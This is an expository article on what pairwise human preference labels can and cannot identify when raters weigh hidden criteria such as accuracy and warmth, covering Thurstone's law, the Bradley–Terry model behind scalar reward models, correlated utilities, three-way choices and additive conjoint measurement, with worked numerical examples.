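# What pairwise human preferences can identify when raters weigh several hidden criteria

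## Pairwise judgments, hidden criteria and the meaning of identification

A pairwise comparison asks a person which of two options is better. Psychologists have used the method since the 1920s to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting, and statisticians use much the same mathematics to rank chess players, wines and scientific journals. More recently, it has become a main source of training data for AI language models. Raters read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers then train the model to produce more of the kind of response that raters pick. The method is appealing because most people find it far easier to say which of two things they prefer than to give either one a calibrated score.

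A *pairwise label* records which of two options a rater chose, but not how strongly the rater preferred it or why. If the rater was asked which option is better all things considered, it is an *overall label* (the literature also says "holistic"). The rater may have weighed several things in making that choice. Suppose one reply to a medical question is accurate but curt and the other is kind but vague. Accuracy and warmth are then two *criteria*, a reply's standing on each is its *criterion level*, and how much a criterion counts in the rater's overall judgment is its *weight*. The label doesn't include the criteria, levels or weights. How much anyone can infer about them, given enough labels, depends on how raters get from what they see to what they choose, so the subject starts with a theory of choice.

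### Thurstone's fluctuating utilities

Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts from the observation that a person who compares the excellence of the same two handwriting specimens on several occasions will sometimes change their verdict. Thurstone concluded that each specimen evokes a response that fluctuates around a most common value, and that the observer picks the specimen whose value is higher on that occasion. He called this response a discriminal process, a deliberately non-committal name for whatever goes on in the observer. Later writers call the fluctuating quantity a utility.

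The fluctuation makes measurement possible. If specimen A beat specimen B every time, the labels would give their order but not the distance between them. Because B sometimes wins, the proportion of wins indicates that distance, since specimens change places more often the closer they are on the scale. Thurstone spaced his scale so that the utilities of each specimen follow a normal curve. In the simplest version, all specimens have the same standard deviation and their fluctuations are uncorrelated. If A wins 84 percent of its comparisons with B, it then lies about 1.4 standard deviations above B. Nobody can check such a scale against right answers, because there are none for handwriting. Thurstone's *Three Psychophysical Laws* calls the proportions "merely proportions of similar judgments".

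Thurstone's law originally applied to a single observer who judges each pair many times. To extend it to a group whose members judge each pair once, he had to assume that the excellence different people see in a specimen also follows a normal curve. He thought this assumption safe unless the group is "split in some curious way" because its members are biased towards or against certain features of what they judge. Raters are split in much this way when some care about accuracy and others about warmth.

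### The Bradley–Terry model and its use in reward models

Thurstone's theory belongs to a wider family, the *random utility models*, in which each option has a utility with a random part and the rater picks the option with the highest utility. Members of the family differ in the shape of the noise. Normal noise gives a *Thurstonian model*. Noise with a double-exponential distribution, as Vojnović and Yun (2017), in *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models*, set out, gives the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability of preferring A to B is

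$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B} = \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here π is a positive strength and s, its logarithm, is the option's score. The log-odds of preferring A to B equal the difference of the scores. A wins 73 percent of the time if its score is one point higher than B's, and 88 percent if it is two points higher. Odds multiply along a chain, so if raters prefer A to B at two to one and B to C at three to one, the model implies that they prefer A to C at six to one. Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 for chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In practice its fit is usually very similar to that of Thurstone's model, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023).

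The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score does not change the result. Cattelan (2012) therefore notes in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that two people can give identical preferences even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all.

To fit the model, one looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. Each label contributes the term log σ(s_winner − s_loser), and the sum of these terms is the log-likelihood. If A wins 73 of 100 comparisons with B, the sum is largest where the score difference equals log(73/27), or about 1. A language model can produce far too many responses for each to have a score of its own, so developers train a neural network that computes the score from the text. The standard recipe, described in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), takes a transformer of the kind that generates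 text, reads off one number r(x, y) at the last token of response y to prompt x, and adjusts the network to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^w) - r(x, y^l)\big),$$

where $y^w$ is the response the rater preferred and $y^l$ the one the rater rejected. The result is a *scalar reward model*: one number for each response, however many criteria the raters had in mind. As with chess ratings, the labels fix this number only up to a constant, a point that Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, make about reward learning in general.

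### Choices from weighted sums

Nothing in the Bradley–Terry model mentions criteria. The simplest way to bring them in is to let each rater add them up. Write $x_{yk}$ for the level of option y on criterion k, and $w_{rk}$ for the weight that rater r gives to that criterion. The rater's utility for the option is then

$$U_{ry} = \sum_k w_{rk}\, x_{yk} + \varepsilon_{ry},$$

where ε is noise that takes a new value at every judgment. With double-exponential noise, the difference between two noise terms follows a logistic curve, and rater r prefers y to z with probability $\sigma\big(\sum_k w_{rk}(x_{yk} - x_{zk})\big)$. Each rater taken alone therefore follows a Bradley–Terry model, with scores of their own.

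Several groups working on reward models use this form. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, train a network to learn the levels from the labels and give each rater a separate vector of weights. They interpret each learned feature as a criterion that people use. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assume the features are known and give relevance, informativeness and style as examples. The form is restrictive. It assumes that the *per-criterion utility*, the value a rater attaches to a level before combining the criteria, equals the level itself, so a step from poor to passable accuracy counts as much as a step of the same size from good to excellent. It also allows a high enough level on one criterion to make up for any shortfall on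 another. But it is the natural place to begin, because anything that cannot be identified in this model also cannot be identified in a more flexible model that contains it as a special case.

An observer sees only the sign of the difference between two such sums. Suppose the first response in a pair is two points more accurate and one point less warm. A rater with weights of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on warmth puts the first response ahead by 1.1. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 put it ahead by 0.2, and a rater who cares only about accuracy, with a weight of 1, puts it ahead by 2. Without noise, all three raters give the same label. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) states that binary choices convey "only the *direction* of a preference".

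Many labels together give more information than one label, because how often a rater prefers one option depends on the size of its lead over the other. But doubling all of a rater's weights and the noise leaves every label, and therefore every frequency, unchanged. Modellers therefore fix the size of the noise by convention and express weights in units of it, so a large estimated weight may belong to a rater who cares a great deal or to one who is merely very consistent.

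### What identification means

*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) traces economists' recognition of this sort of problem to Philip Wright, who pointed out in 1915 that what looked like an upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was a supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand. More years of data on prices and quantities would not have settled which curve it was.

Two models are *observationally equivalent* if they give every possible observation the same probability. A quantity is *identifiable* if it has the same value in all observationally equivalent models, so that unlimited data of the kind at hand would determine it. The rater with doubled weights and doubled noise is observationally equivalent to the original one, so the absolute size of a weight is not identifiable. The doubling leaves the ratio of two weights unchanged, but the ratio is identifiable only if it is also the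 same in every other observationally equivalent model. Data can also rule out some values of a quantity without narrowing it to one, which Lewbel calls set identification.

A failure of identification is easily confused with two other problems. The first is estimation error, which more data reduces. A thousand labels on an evenly split pair give the percentage with a standard error of about 1.6 points, and a hundred thousand labels cut that to 0.16. Much statistical work, including Vojnović and Yun's, concerns how fast this error shrinks. When a quantity is not identifiable, extra labels only sharpen the estimate of a percentage that both rival models predict.

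The other problem is misspecification, where the model does not allow for the true process. For example, an additive model is misspecified for a rater who rejects any response containing a factual error, however kind the response is. More labels do not fix this either. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry training then aims at the member of the Bradley–Terry family whose choice probabilities are closest to the real ones, on average over the pairs in the data. Misspecification can sometimes be detected from the data. If raters prefer A to B at odds of two to one and B to C at three to one, Bradley–Terry implies odds of six to one for A over C, so even odds would show that the model is wrong. No such check can distinguish observationally equivalent models, because they fit the data equally well.

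### Three kinds of data

What can be identified depends on what information accompanies the labels. Labels are *anonymous* if nobody can link them to the raters who gave them, or if each rater gave only one. With unlimited anonymous labels, one learns only the percentage of the population's judgments that favour each side of each pair compared. Under the weighted-sum model, that percentage is the average of the raters' individual probabilities of favouring that side.

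*Repeated labels* are several labels known to come from the same rater, whether on the same pair or on different ones. They also show which choices go together in one person. Collecting them need not take much extra work. Barreto and colleagues ask only for an anonymous rater ID, and point out that this information already exists when the labels are collected.

In the third situation, the criterion levels are *measured*, so the analyst knows how accurate and how warm each response is and needs to find only the weights. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Bradley Terry model* credits A. Springall with a version of the model for this case, in which the logarithm of each option's strength is a weighted sum of measured variables. It still matters a great deal whether the labels are anonymous or each rater gives many labels. Chidambaram and colleagues show that when the levels are known, many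 labels from a single rater determine that rater's weights, provided the pairs differ in enough independent ways. With only one label from each rater, the distribution of weights in the population can remain unidentified even when the levels are known.

### Two populations with the same labels

For example, suppose three responses have (accuracy, warmth) levels a = (2, 0), b = (0, 2) and c = (1, 1), and the noise is logistic, as above. In population S (split), half the raters have weights (1, 0) and care only about accuracy, and the other half have weights (0, 1) and care only about warmth. In population H (homogeneous), every rater has weights (0.5, 0.5).

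An accuracy rater in S values a at 2, c at 1 and b at 0, and so prefers a to b with probability σ(2), or 88.1 percent. A warmth rater swaps the values of a and b, and so prefers a to b with probability σ(−2), or 11.9 percent. The average of the two probabilities is exactly 50 percent. In H every rater values all three responses at 1, so noise alone decides each pair.

| Comparison | Difference in (accuracy, warmth) | S: accuracy raters | S: warmth raters | S: all labels | H: all labels |
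|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a preferred to b | (2, −2) | 88.1% | 11.9% | 50% | 50% |
| a preferred to c | (1, −1) | 73.1% | 26.9% | 50% | 50% |
| c preferred to b | (1, −1) | 73.1% | 26.9% | 50% | 50% |

The two populations are therefore observationally equivalent on these pairs under anonymous labels, even when the levels are known. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that any test that uses such labels to guess which population produced them errs at least half the time for at least one of the two populations. Checking the model's fit would not reveal the problem either. A Bradley–Terry model that gives a, b and c equal scores reproduces every percentage in the last two columns exactly, although it describes no rater in S.

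The distinction matters when choosing a response. Barreto and colleagues describe a game in which a player picks one of two responses and wins if a randomly drawn user prefers it. If the responses are a and b, a player who chooses without knowing who the user is wins half the time in either population. A player who knows who the user is before choosing wins 88 percent of the time in S but still only half the time in H. Tailoring responses to individual users therefore helps only in S, even though both populations produce the same labels.

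Part of the difficulty is that all three pairs trade accuracy for warmth at one to one. If we add a response at (3, 1) and compare it with c, the two differ only in accuracy, by two points. Population S prefers the new response 69 percent of the time and population H 73 percent, so enough anonymous labels would separate them. We still could not conclude from those labels that raters are divided, because a population in which everyone has weights of about (0.4, 0.4) also gives 69 percent on the new pair and an even split on the old ones. Ruling that population out requires another pair, such as one with a wider gap in accuracy.

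For some populations, no choice of pairs is enough. Chidambaram and colleagues consider one in which half the raters have a weight vector β and the other half have −β. Since σ(t) and σ(−t) add up to 1, every pair splits evenly whatever its levels, just as it would if every rater had weights of zero and tossed a coin. Population S is a shifted version of this. Its two weight vectors are (0.5, 0.5) plus and minus (0.5, −0.5), and the shared part drops out on one-to-one trades. Telling the divided raters from the coin-tossers requires other kinds of observations, such as repeated labels or choices among three responses at once.

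## Average utility, spread and correlation in Thurstone's model

In populations S and H, every response has the same average utility. The populations differ in how far individual raters depart from that average, and in whether a rater who values one response more than most people do also values another more. The Bradley–Terry model has no parameters for either, but the full version of Thurstone's law does. It gives each option i an average utility $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$, gives each pair of options a correlation $\rho_{ij}$, and sets

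$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2-2\rho_{ij}\sigma_i\sigma_j}}\right),$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The denominator is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities. A percentage therefore fixes only a ratio. If raters prefer i to j 69 percent of the time, the average gap is half a standard deviation, which could mean a small gap among raters who nearly agree or a large gap among raters who are far apart.

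### Thurstone's five cases

Thurstone set out five versions of the law, each simpler than the one before. Case I is the full law for a single observer, and Case II is the full law for a group. Case III assumes that every correlation is zero. Case IV also assumes that the standard deviations do not differ much, which makes the equation linear. Case V assumes that they are all equal. Thurstone thought Case V was good enough for coarse scaling, but warned against assuming it without an experimental test.

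Even Case I needs a restriction, so Thurstone assumed one correlation for all pairs. He saw that if each pair could have its own, every observed percentage would add an unknown, and the unknowns would always outnumber the equations. With a single correlation, n specimens give 2n − 1 unknowns: n averages and n standard deviations, minus one of each to set the scale's zero and unit, plus the correlation. At least five specimens are needed, which give ten percentages for nine unknowns.

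Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution, though. If all five averages are equal, all ten percentages are 50 whatever the standard deviations and the correlation are.

### Correlation from shared criteria

Thurstone justified setting the correlation to zero by considering how a single observer's judgments fluctuate. An observer in a generous mood may see more excellence than usual in both specimens, which raises the correlation. A contrast effect, in which one fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse, lowers it. He expected contrast to be slight for complex specimens such as handwriting, and thought it safe to assume zero correlation for them. This reasoning does not apply to a group of raters who weigh criteria differently, because complex options give them more to differ over.

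In the weighted-sum model, the correlation comes from differences in how raters weight the criteria. Suppose the weight on criterion k varies between raters with variance $v_k$, independently of the other weights. Leaving noise aside, the covariance between the utilities of options y and z is $\sum_k v_k x_{yk} x_{zk}$. Two options that both score high on accuracy have correlated utilities, because a rater who cares unusually much about accuracy values both unusually highly. If the weights on accuracy and warmth have equal variances, the utility of the response a = (2, 0) has a correlation of 0.71 with that of the compromise c = (1, 1) and none with that of b = (0, 2). In population S, more weight on accuracy means less on warmth, so the utilities of a and b have a correlation of −1.

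Correlation can also make a trivial improvement look large. Let A′ be response A with a spelling mistake corrected, and let B be an unrelated response. Suppose all three utilities have a standard deviation of 1, with averages of 0 for A and B and 0.1 for A′. Raters disagree about A′ in almost the same way as they disagree about A, so the difference between their utilities for the two might have a standard deviation of only 0.05. Raters then prefer A′ to A 97.7 percent of the time, which is odds of 43 to one. They split evenly between A and B, and prefer A′ to B 52.8 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the even split between A and B would imply that raters also prefer A′ to B at odds of 43 to one.

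Cattelan calls the property that fails here strong stochastic transitivity. It requires that if i beats j and j beats k, each at least half the time, then i's win rate against k is at least the larger of those two rates. The Bradley–Terry model and Thurstone's Case V both have this property. With free correlations, only a weaker version holds, in which i's win rate against k is at least the smaller of the two rates.

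### Changes that no choice can reveal

A rater's choices stay the same, however many options there are, if we add a constant to all the utilities or multiply them all by the same positive number. They also stay the same if we add a random term that takes the same value for every option, such as a rater's general generosity. Suppose three utilities and a shared term are independent, each with variance 1. Adding the shared term to each utility raises every variance to 2 and every correlation to 0.5 without changing any choice.

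The shared term may itself be related to the utilities, for example if the most generous raters are also the ones who most like option 1. To cover all such cases, write Σ for the covariance matrix of the utilities and **1** for a column of ones. The change is then

$$\Sigma \;\to\; \Sigma + d\,\mathbf{1}^\top + \mathbf{1}\,d^\top,$$

where d contains one freely chosen number for each option, provided that the result is still a valid covariance matrix.

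Now we can count. A model of n options starts with n averages, n variances and n(n−1)/2 covariances. Fixing the constant removes one of these, fixing the shared term removes n, and fixing the scale removes one more. That leaves

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} + n - 2$$

free parameters. Anonymous pairwise labels supply only n(n−1)/2 percentages, one for each pair, so they fall short by n − 2. Three options have four free parameters and three percentages, and ten options have 53 and 45.

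### One table of percentages, infinitely many models

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that every Thurstonian model with three or more options has this shortfall, assuming the utilities have no exact linear relationship beyond the one their normalisation imposes. Whatever the averages and covariances are, infinitely many other combinations give the same percentage for every pair, even with the constant, the shared term and the scale fixed.

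If all the averages are equal, the numerator in Thurstone's law is zero, so every pair splits evenly whatever the covariance matrix. If only two options have equal averages, one can usually change the covariance between those two without changing anything else. If all the averages differ, the proof moves some of them slightly and then adjusts the spread of each difference to keep every ratio the same.

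For example, suppose three options have average utilities of 0, 1 and 2, with independent fluctuations that each have variance 0.5. The difference between any two options then has a standard deviation of 1. The middle option beats the bottom one 84.1 percent of the time, the top beats the middle equally often, and the top beats the bottom 97.7 percent of the time. Now suppose the middle option's average is 1.2 instead, and the standard deviation is 1.2 for its difference from the bottom option, 0.8 for its difference from the top option, and still 1 for the difference between top and bottom. All three percentages stay the same, because the ratio of average difference to standard deviation is unchanged for each pair.

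The lead of top over bottom is the sum of the other two leads, so the standard deviations of the three leads must satisfy the triangle inequality. That keeps the middle option's average between 0.5 and 1.5, or between a quarter and three quarters of the way from bottom to top. Pairwise labels therefore identify the order of the three averages and a range for the middle one, which is set identification in Lewbel's sense. Case V would place the middle option exactly halfway, but only because it assumes equal spreads and zero correlations.

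### Red buses and blue buses

Choices among three options can provide information that pairwise choices do not. The standard example comes from Gerard Debreu's 1960 review of a book by R. Duncan Luce. Luce's theory is based on the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, meaning that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on what else is available. The Bradley–Terry model has this property when extended to larger sets by making each option's probability proportional to its strength π. Economists call this extension the logit model.

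Suppose commuters split evenly between a red bus and a blue bus. A second company then starts running an identical red bus, and commuters also split evenly between the two red buses. People who preferred the blue bus have no reason to switch, so one would expect it to keep half the passengers and the red buses to get a quarter each. Independence of irrelevant alternatives instead implies that each bus gets a third.

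A Thurstonian model gets this right by giving the red buses highly correlated utilities. When all averages are equal, a standard formula for the normal distribution gives the probability that option i is the best of three as

$$\frac14 + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi},$$

where ρ is the correlation between i's lead over one rival and its lead over the other. With independent utilities and equal spreads, ρ is 0.5 and each option wins a third of the time. If the red buses have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and none with the blue one, the blue bus wins 45 percent of the time. As their correlation approaches 1, its share approaches one half. Every pairwise split is 50–50 throughout.

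Populations S and H also differ in this way. When asked for the best of a, b and c, population H chooses each a third of the time. In S, accuracy raters choose a 67 percent of the time, c 24 percent and b 9 percent, and warmth raters reverse the figures for a and b. Together they choose a and b 38 percent of the time each and the compromise c 24 percent. Population S therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, even though each of its raters obeys it.

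### How choices among three identify the model

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed utilities, three-way data determine all the free parameters. Their argument uses pairwise labels and best-of-three choices together. When j beats k, either j is the best of the three or i is above it, so

$$P(i \succ j \succ k) = P(j \succ k) - P(j \text{ is the best of the three}).$$

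This gives the probability of each of the six possible rankings of three options. Best-of-three choices alone would give only two independent percentages for four parameters. The six rankings give five, and the extra one allows a limited check on the assumption of normality.

The rest of the argument is easier to follow as geometry:

1. Each pairwise percentage gives the average lead of one option over another, in units of that lead's own standard deviation.
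2. Once these leads are known, the probability that two comparisons go a particular way together rises steadily with the correlation between the two leads. An observed frequency therefore matches exactly one correlation.
3. Because one lead is the sum of the other two, the three standard deviations behave like the sides of a triangle, and the correlations give its angles. The angles fix the triangle's shape, and only its overall size remains arbitrary.
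4. Multiplying each standardised lead by its standard deviation gives the gaps between the averages.
5. With more than three options, two triples that share a pair must agree on the standard deviation of that pair's difference. This puts all the triangles on the same scale.

The number of rankings needed grows with the square of the number of options and the inverse square of the tolerated error, apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling the options or halving the error therefore requires about four times as many rankings. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also show that no method can do much better in either respect, because each pair of options has to appear together often enough to measure its covariance.

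Lopsided choices are harder to deal with. The guarantee contains a factor of $\gamma^{-24}$, where γ is a lower limit on the probability of every ranking of every triple. If one option almost always comes last, γ is tiny, and each halving of γ multiplies the guaranteed sample size by about 17 million. This is an upper bound, and the paper's lower bound does not show that so many rankings are necessary. But the guarantee is of little use for sets that mix excellent options with very poor ones.

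### Tests on sushi, jokes and films

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues then tested whether the correlations help to predict choices. They took six options, gave each model a user's ranking of four of them, and had it predict which of the other two the user would prefer. A model with correlations can use the ranking in its prediction, but the logit model ignores it because it treats utilities as independent. The table gives the median percentage of correct predictions for the logit model and for a Thurstonian model with free covariances, fitted either to pairwise labels or to three-way choices.

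| Data | Logit | Thurstonian, pairwise | Thurstonian, three-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated: equal averages, random covariances | 50 | 51 | 67 |
| Simulated: random averages, independent utilities | 70 | 66 | 70 |
| Simulated: random averages, random covariances | 63 | 68 | 71 |
| Sushi, where every user ranked every item | 66 | 65 | 68 |
| Jokes | 61 | 59 | 61 |
| Netflix films with at least 150,000 ratings | 61 | 56 | 61 |

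In the first row, where the averages are equal, a model fitted to pairwise labels does no better than guessing, which matches the theory. In the second row there are no correlations, but the pairwise fit estimated some and scored four points below the logit model. In the third row the pairwise fit scored five points above the logit model. When averages differ, the percentages rule out some covariance matrices but do not identify a single one.

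Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the Thurstonian model on real preferences, using sixteen combinations of dataset, selection rule and item description. In all sixteen, the model did better when trained on three-way choices than on pairwise labels, and the pairwise version did worse than the plain logit model. Fitting correlations that pairwise data cannot identify therefore made the results worse. The three-way version beat the logit model in only one combination, the sushi data in the table, and tied with it to the nearest point in fourteen. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute the small gains to large differences in average popularity in these datasets.

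Correlation mattered more in choosing items for a short menu, because a second item adds little if it pleases the same people as the first, however high its average utility. All the models chose toro, or fatty tuna, for a menu of one. For a menu of two, the logit model added maguro, another cut of tuna. The three-way model instead paired sea urchin with tuna, because people disagree about sea urchin and those who like it tend to be less keen on tuna. More people in the test group found their favourite on menus chosen this way.

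### Repeated labels and classes of covariance matrices

Collecting several labels from each rater also helps identify correlation, because it shows which judgments the same rater tends to make. In population S, 30 percent of raters prefer a to c and also c to b, compared with 25 percent in H, although each comparison alone splits evenly in both populations.

Psychologists have studied the design in which every rater judges every pair. Thurstone's original model does not quite suit this design, because a rater with one fixed set of utilities would never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Four options allow 64 patterns of answers, and only 24 of them are free of such cycles. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández (2007), in *Identification and Small Sample Estimation of Thurstone's Unrestricted Model for Paired Comparisons*, report that Yoshio Takane solved the problem in 1987 by adding a separate random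 error to each comparison, and that n + 2 constraints are then enough to identify the model. We removed the same number of parameters above, so repeated labels recover everything except the changes that no choice can reveal.

Those changes still matter when someone interprets the results. Cattelan gives an example of two covariance matrices that no data of this kind can separate:

$$\Sigma_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.125 & 0\\ 0.125 & 1.5 & 0.375\\ 0 & 0.375 & 1.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

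The second matrix is the first plus a shared term, with d = (−1/8, 1/4, 1/8). Both give the difference between any two utilities a variance of 2, and both give the same covariances between differences. But in the first, the three options are equally divisive and their utilities are uncorrelated. In the second, option 2's utility has twice the variance of option 1's, and the utilities of options 2 and 3 have a correlation of 0.27.

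Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt (2005), in *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data*, encountered this problem in a survey of 57 Spanish psychology students, who ranked four career areas. Case V, which treats preferences for the four areas as unrelated, fitted the rankings adequately, and more complicated models did not fit significantly better. But they also construct an equivalent model with a correlation of −0.25 between academic and educational psychology and 0.36 between clinical and industrial psychology. They conclude that the data are consistent with unrelated preferences but do not establish them.

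Assuming that every option has the same variance turns Σ into a table of correlations, but Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández show that this still leaves one number free. Every correlation ρ can be replaced by cρ + 1 − c, with the same c for every pair, as long as the resulting table is valid. They analysed the answers of 96 female students who said which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour. In one solution, preferences for Nancy Reagan and Hillary Clinton had a correlation of −0.37. With c = 1.10 the model fitted exactly as well, but that correlation became −0.51, and the one between Reagan and the athlete Jackie Joyner-Kersee changed sign, from 0.04 to −0.05. Cattelan finds the same ambiguity in data from 303 Viennese students choosing between universities abroad, where the correlation between London and Barcelona moves from 0.06 to −0.06.

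The transformation multiplies every value of 1 − ρ by c, so the ratios between these values stay fixed. In both solutions, 1 − ρ is about five times as large for Reagan and Clinton as for Reagan and Barbara Bush. These ratios are enough to predict choices among the same options. Measuring how much raters differ about a single option requires an outside reference point, such as an anchor question. The hidden criteria are also difficult to infer from the matrix, because different sets of criteria, related by a rotation, can produce the same matrix.

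### Were the 2025 guarantees the first?

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues claim too broadly that their theorems are the first identifiability guarantees for Thurstonian models with correlated utilities. Tsai's *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models* (2000) had already divided the covariance matrices for ranking data into equivalence classes and fully described the classes that contain Case III and Case V. Tsai's *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Paired Comparison Models Under Multiple Judgment* (2003) did similar work for raters who judge every pair, and the studies of careers and celebrities both build on it. The 2025 paper does not cite Tsai, though it cites a 1991 paper by David Bunch about which parameters can be estimated in such models.

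The newer theorems prove that anonymous pairwise labels are never enough, whereas Thurstone only counted unknowns. They also show that rankings of three options are enough, however many options there are in total, and how many rankings one needs. This makes data collection much easier, because each rater only has to rank three options once. Judging every pair among ten options takes 45 comparisons per rater, and Cattelan thinks people are unlikely to do it for more than ten.

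Both designs work for the same reason, since a ranking of three is a small set of repeated labels, with three pairwise preferences from one rater at one moment. But a single ranking cannot separate a rater's lasting tastes from passing fluctuations, because both are part of the utilities the rater had when answering.

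## When the criteria are known: weights and value functions from overall choices

Thurstone's model treats each response as a single object with an average utility. If someone has measured the criterion levels, only the rater's valuation of them is hidden. *Additive conjoint measurement*, the theory for this case, grew out of a dispute over whether psychologists can measure anything.

Physicists can measure length because they can lay rods end to end. In 1940 the majority of a British Association commission declared fundamental measurement in psychology impossible, because nobody can join two sensations in this way. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, recount how Gerard Debreu in 1960, and R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey in 1964 under weaker assumptions, used trade-offs instead. If a rater would give up exactly one step of warmth for a certain gain in accuracy, the step and the gain are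 worth the same to that rater, and either can be used as a unit for measuring the other criterion. The standard treatment of the theory is *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), by David Krantz, Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky.

### Conditions for an additive value function

The theory begins with choices free of noise. It asks when there are functions $v_1$ and $v_2$ such that a rater finds response x at least as good as response y exactly when

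$$v_1(x_1) + v_2(x_2) \ge v_1(y_1) + v_2(y_2).$$

Each function combines the per-criterion utility with the weight. The weighted-sum model is the special case $v_k(x_k) = w_k x_k$. Besides a complete ranking without cycles, the theory needs four conditions:

- *Independence.* If the rater prefers the more accurate of two equally warm responses, this remains true whatever level of warmth they share. Preferences over meals often violate the condition, since many people want red wine with beef but white wine with fish.
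- *Double cancellation.* Write (a, w) for a response with accuracy a and warmth w. If (a₁, w₂) is at least as good as (a₂, w₁), and (a₂, w₃) is at least as good as (a₃, w₂), then (a₁, w₃) must be at least as good as (a₃, w₁). Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the terms for a₂ and w₂ shows why.
- *Solvability.* If one level of warmth makes a response better than some target and another makes it worse, a level in between makes it exactly as good.
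- *The Archimedean condition.* No level is infinitely better than another, so enough equal steps will pass any level.

Bouyssou and Pirlot's *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* uses the Thomsen condition, a version of double cancellation for indifference. This condition is unnecessary when three or more criteria matter to the rater, because independence must then hold for groups of criteria as well as for single ones.

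Under these conditions the value functions $v_1$ and $v_2$ exist, and any other pair that represents the same choices has the form $\alpha v_1 + \beta_1$ and $\alpha v_2 + \beta_2$, with the same positive $\alpha$ in both. We can set the zero of each function separately, but the two share a unit, so we can say that a certain gain in accuracy is worth twice a certain gain in warmth. Whether a response's accuracy is worth more than its warmth depends on where we put the two zeros, so the choices don't determine it.

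### Building a standard sequence

The proof also gives a measuring procedure. Suppose accuracy is the percentage of correct claims in a response and warmth is a score from 0 to 10. The procedure starts from a response with 50 percent accuracy and warmth 2, and uses the step from 50 to 60 percent accuracy as the unit of value.

1. Ask the rater what warmth would make a 50 percent response exactly as good as a 60 percent response with warmth 2. If the answer is 3, the step from 2 to 3 in warmth is worth one unit.
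2. Ask what warmth would make a 50 percent response as good as a 60 percent response with warmth 3, and continue from each answer. If the rater says 4.5 and then 7, the warmth levels 2, 3, 4.5 and 7 have values 0, 1, 2 and 3.
3. Now use the step from 2 to 3 in warmth as the rod. Ask what accuracy, with warmth 2, would be as good as 60 percent with warmth 3. If the rater says 75 and the next question gives 95, the accuracy levels 50, 60, 75 and 95 also have values 0, 1, 2 and 3.
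4. Check the result. A 75 percent response with warmth 3 and a 60 percent response with warmth 4.5 both have a total value of 3, so the rater should be indifferent between them. The earlier answers do not guarantee this. Double cancellation does.

Using a smaller unit gives values for the points in between. This rater's value functions flatten out. The third unit of warmth takes 2.5 points, whereas the first took only one. A model with a single weight for warmth would not capture this flattening.

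Nobody asked the rater how important accuracy is. Bouyssou and Pirlot think setting weights by asking which criterion is "more important" makes no sense, because importance depends on the range of levels. Over the ranges above, accuracy and warmth each contribute three units. If the available responses varied in warmth only between 2 and 3, accuracy would contribute three times as much as warmth, even though the rater's values had not changed. A weight also depends on the units of measurement. Recording accuracy as a fraction instead of a percentage makes its weight a hundred times larger.

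The procedure is demanding because it uses imaginary options, relies on exact indifference, and carries any error in an early answer into all the later ones. According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, decision analysts seldom use it. Narens and Luce report that psychologists built such sequences for loudness in the 1970s, but an experimenter can set the intensity of a tone far more precisely than the warmth of a paragraph.

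Without finely graded levels, even perfect data can leave the value functions undetermined. In an example adapted from Bouyssou and Pirlot, accuracy has three levels (good, fair and poor) and warmth has two (high and low). A rater ranks the six combinations from best to worst: good and high, fair and high, good and low, poor and high, fair and low, poor and low. One set of values that fits is 3 for good accuracy, 0 for poor, 3 for high warmth and 0.5 for low. Fair accuracy can then have any value between 0.5 and 2.5, even with all fifteen pairwise labels known. Linear programming can find every set of values that fits such a ranking, or show that none exists.

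### Weights from noisy choices

Noise in a rater's choices can make up for missing levels. If the noise is logistic, the log-odds that a rater prefers one response to another equal the difference in their total values. We can then place fair accuracy between poor and good by counting how often the rater prefers good to fair and fair to poor at equal warmth. This result depends on the noise being logistic. An analyst who knows only that the noise is symmetric and the same for every pair can still treat an even split as indifference, but must then build standard sequences.

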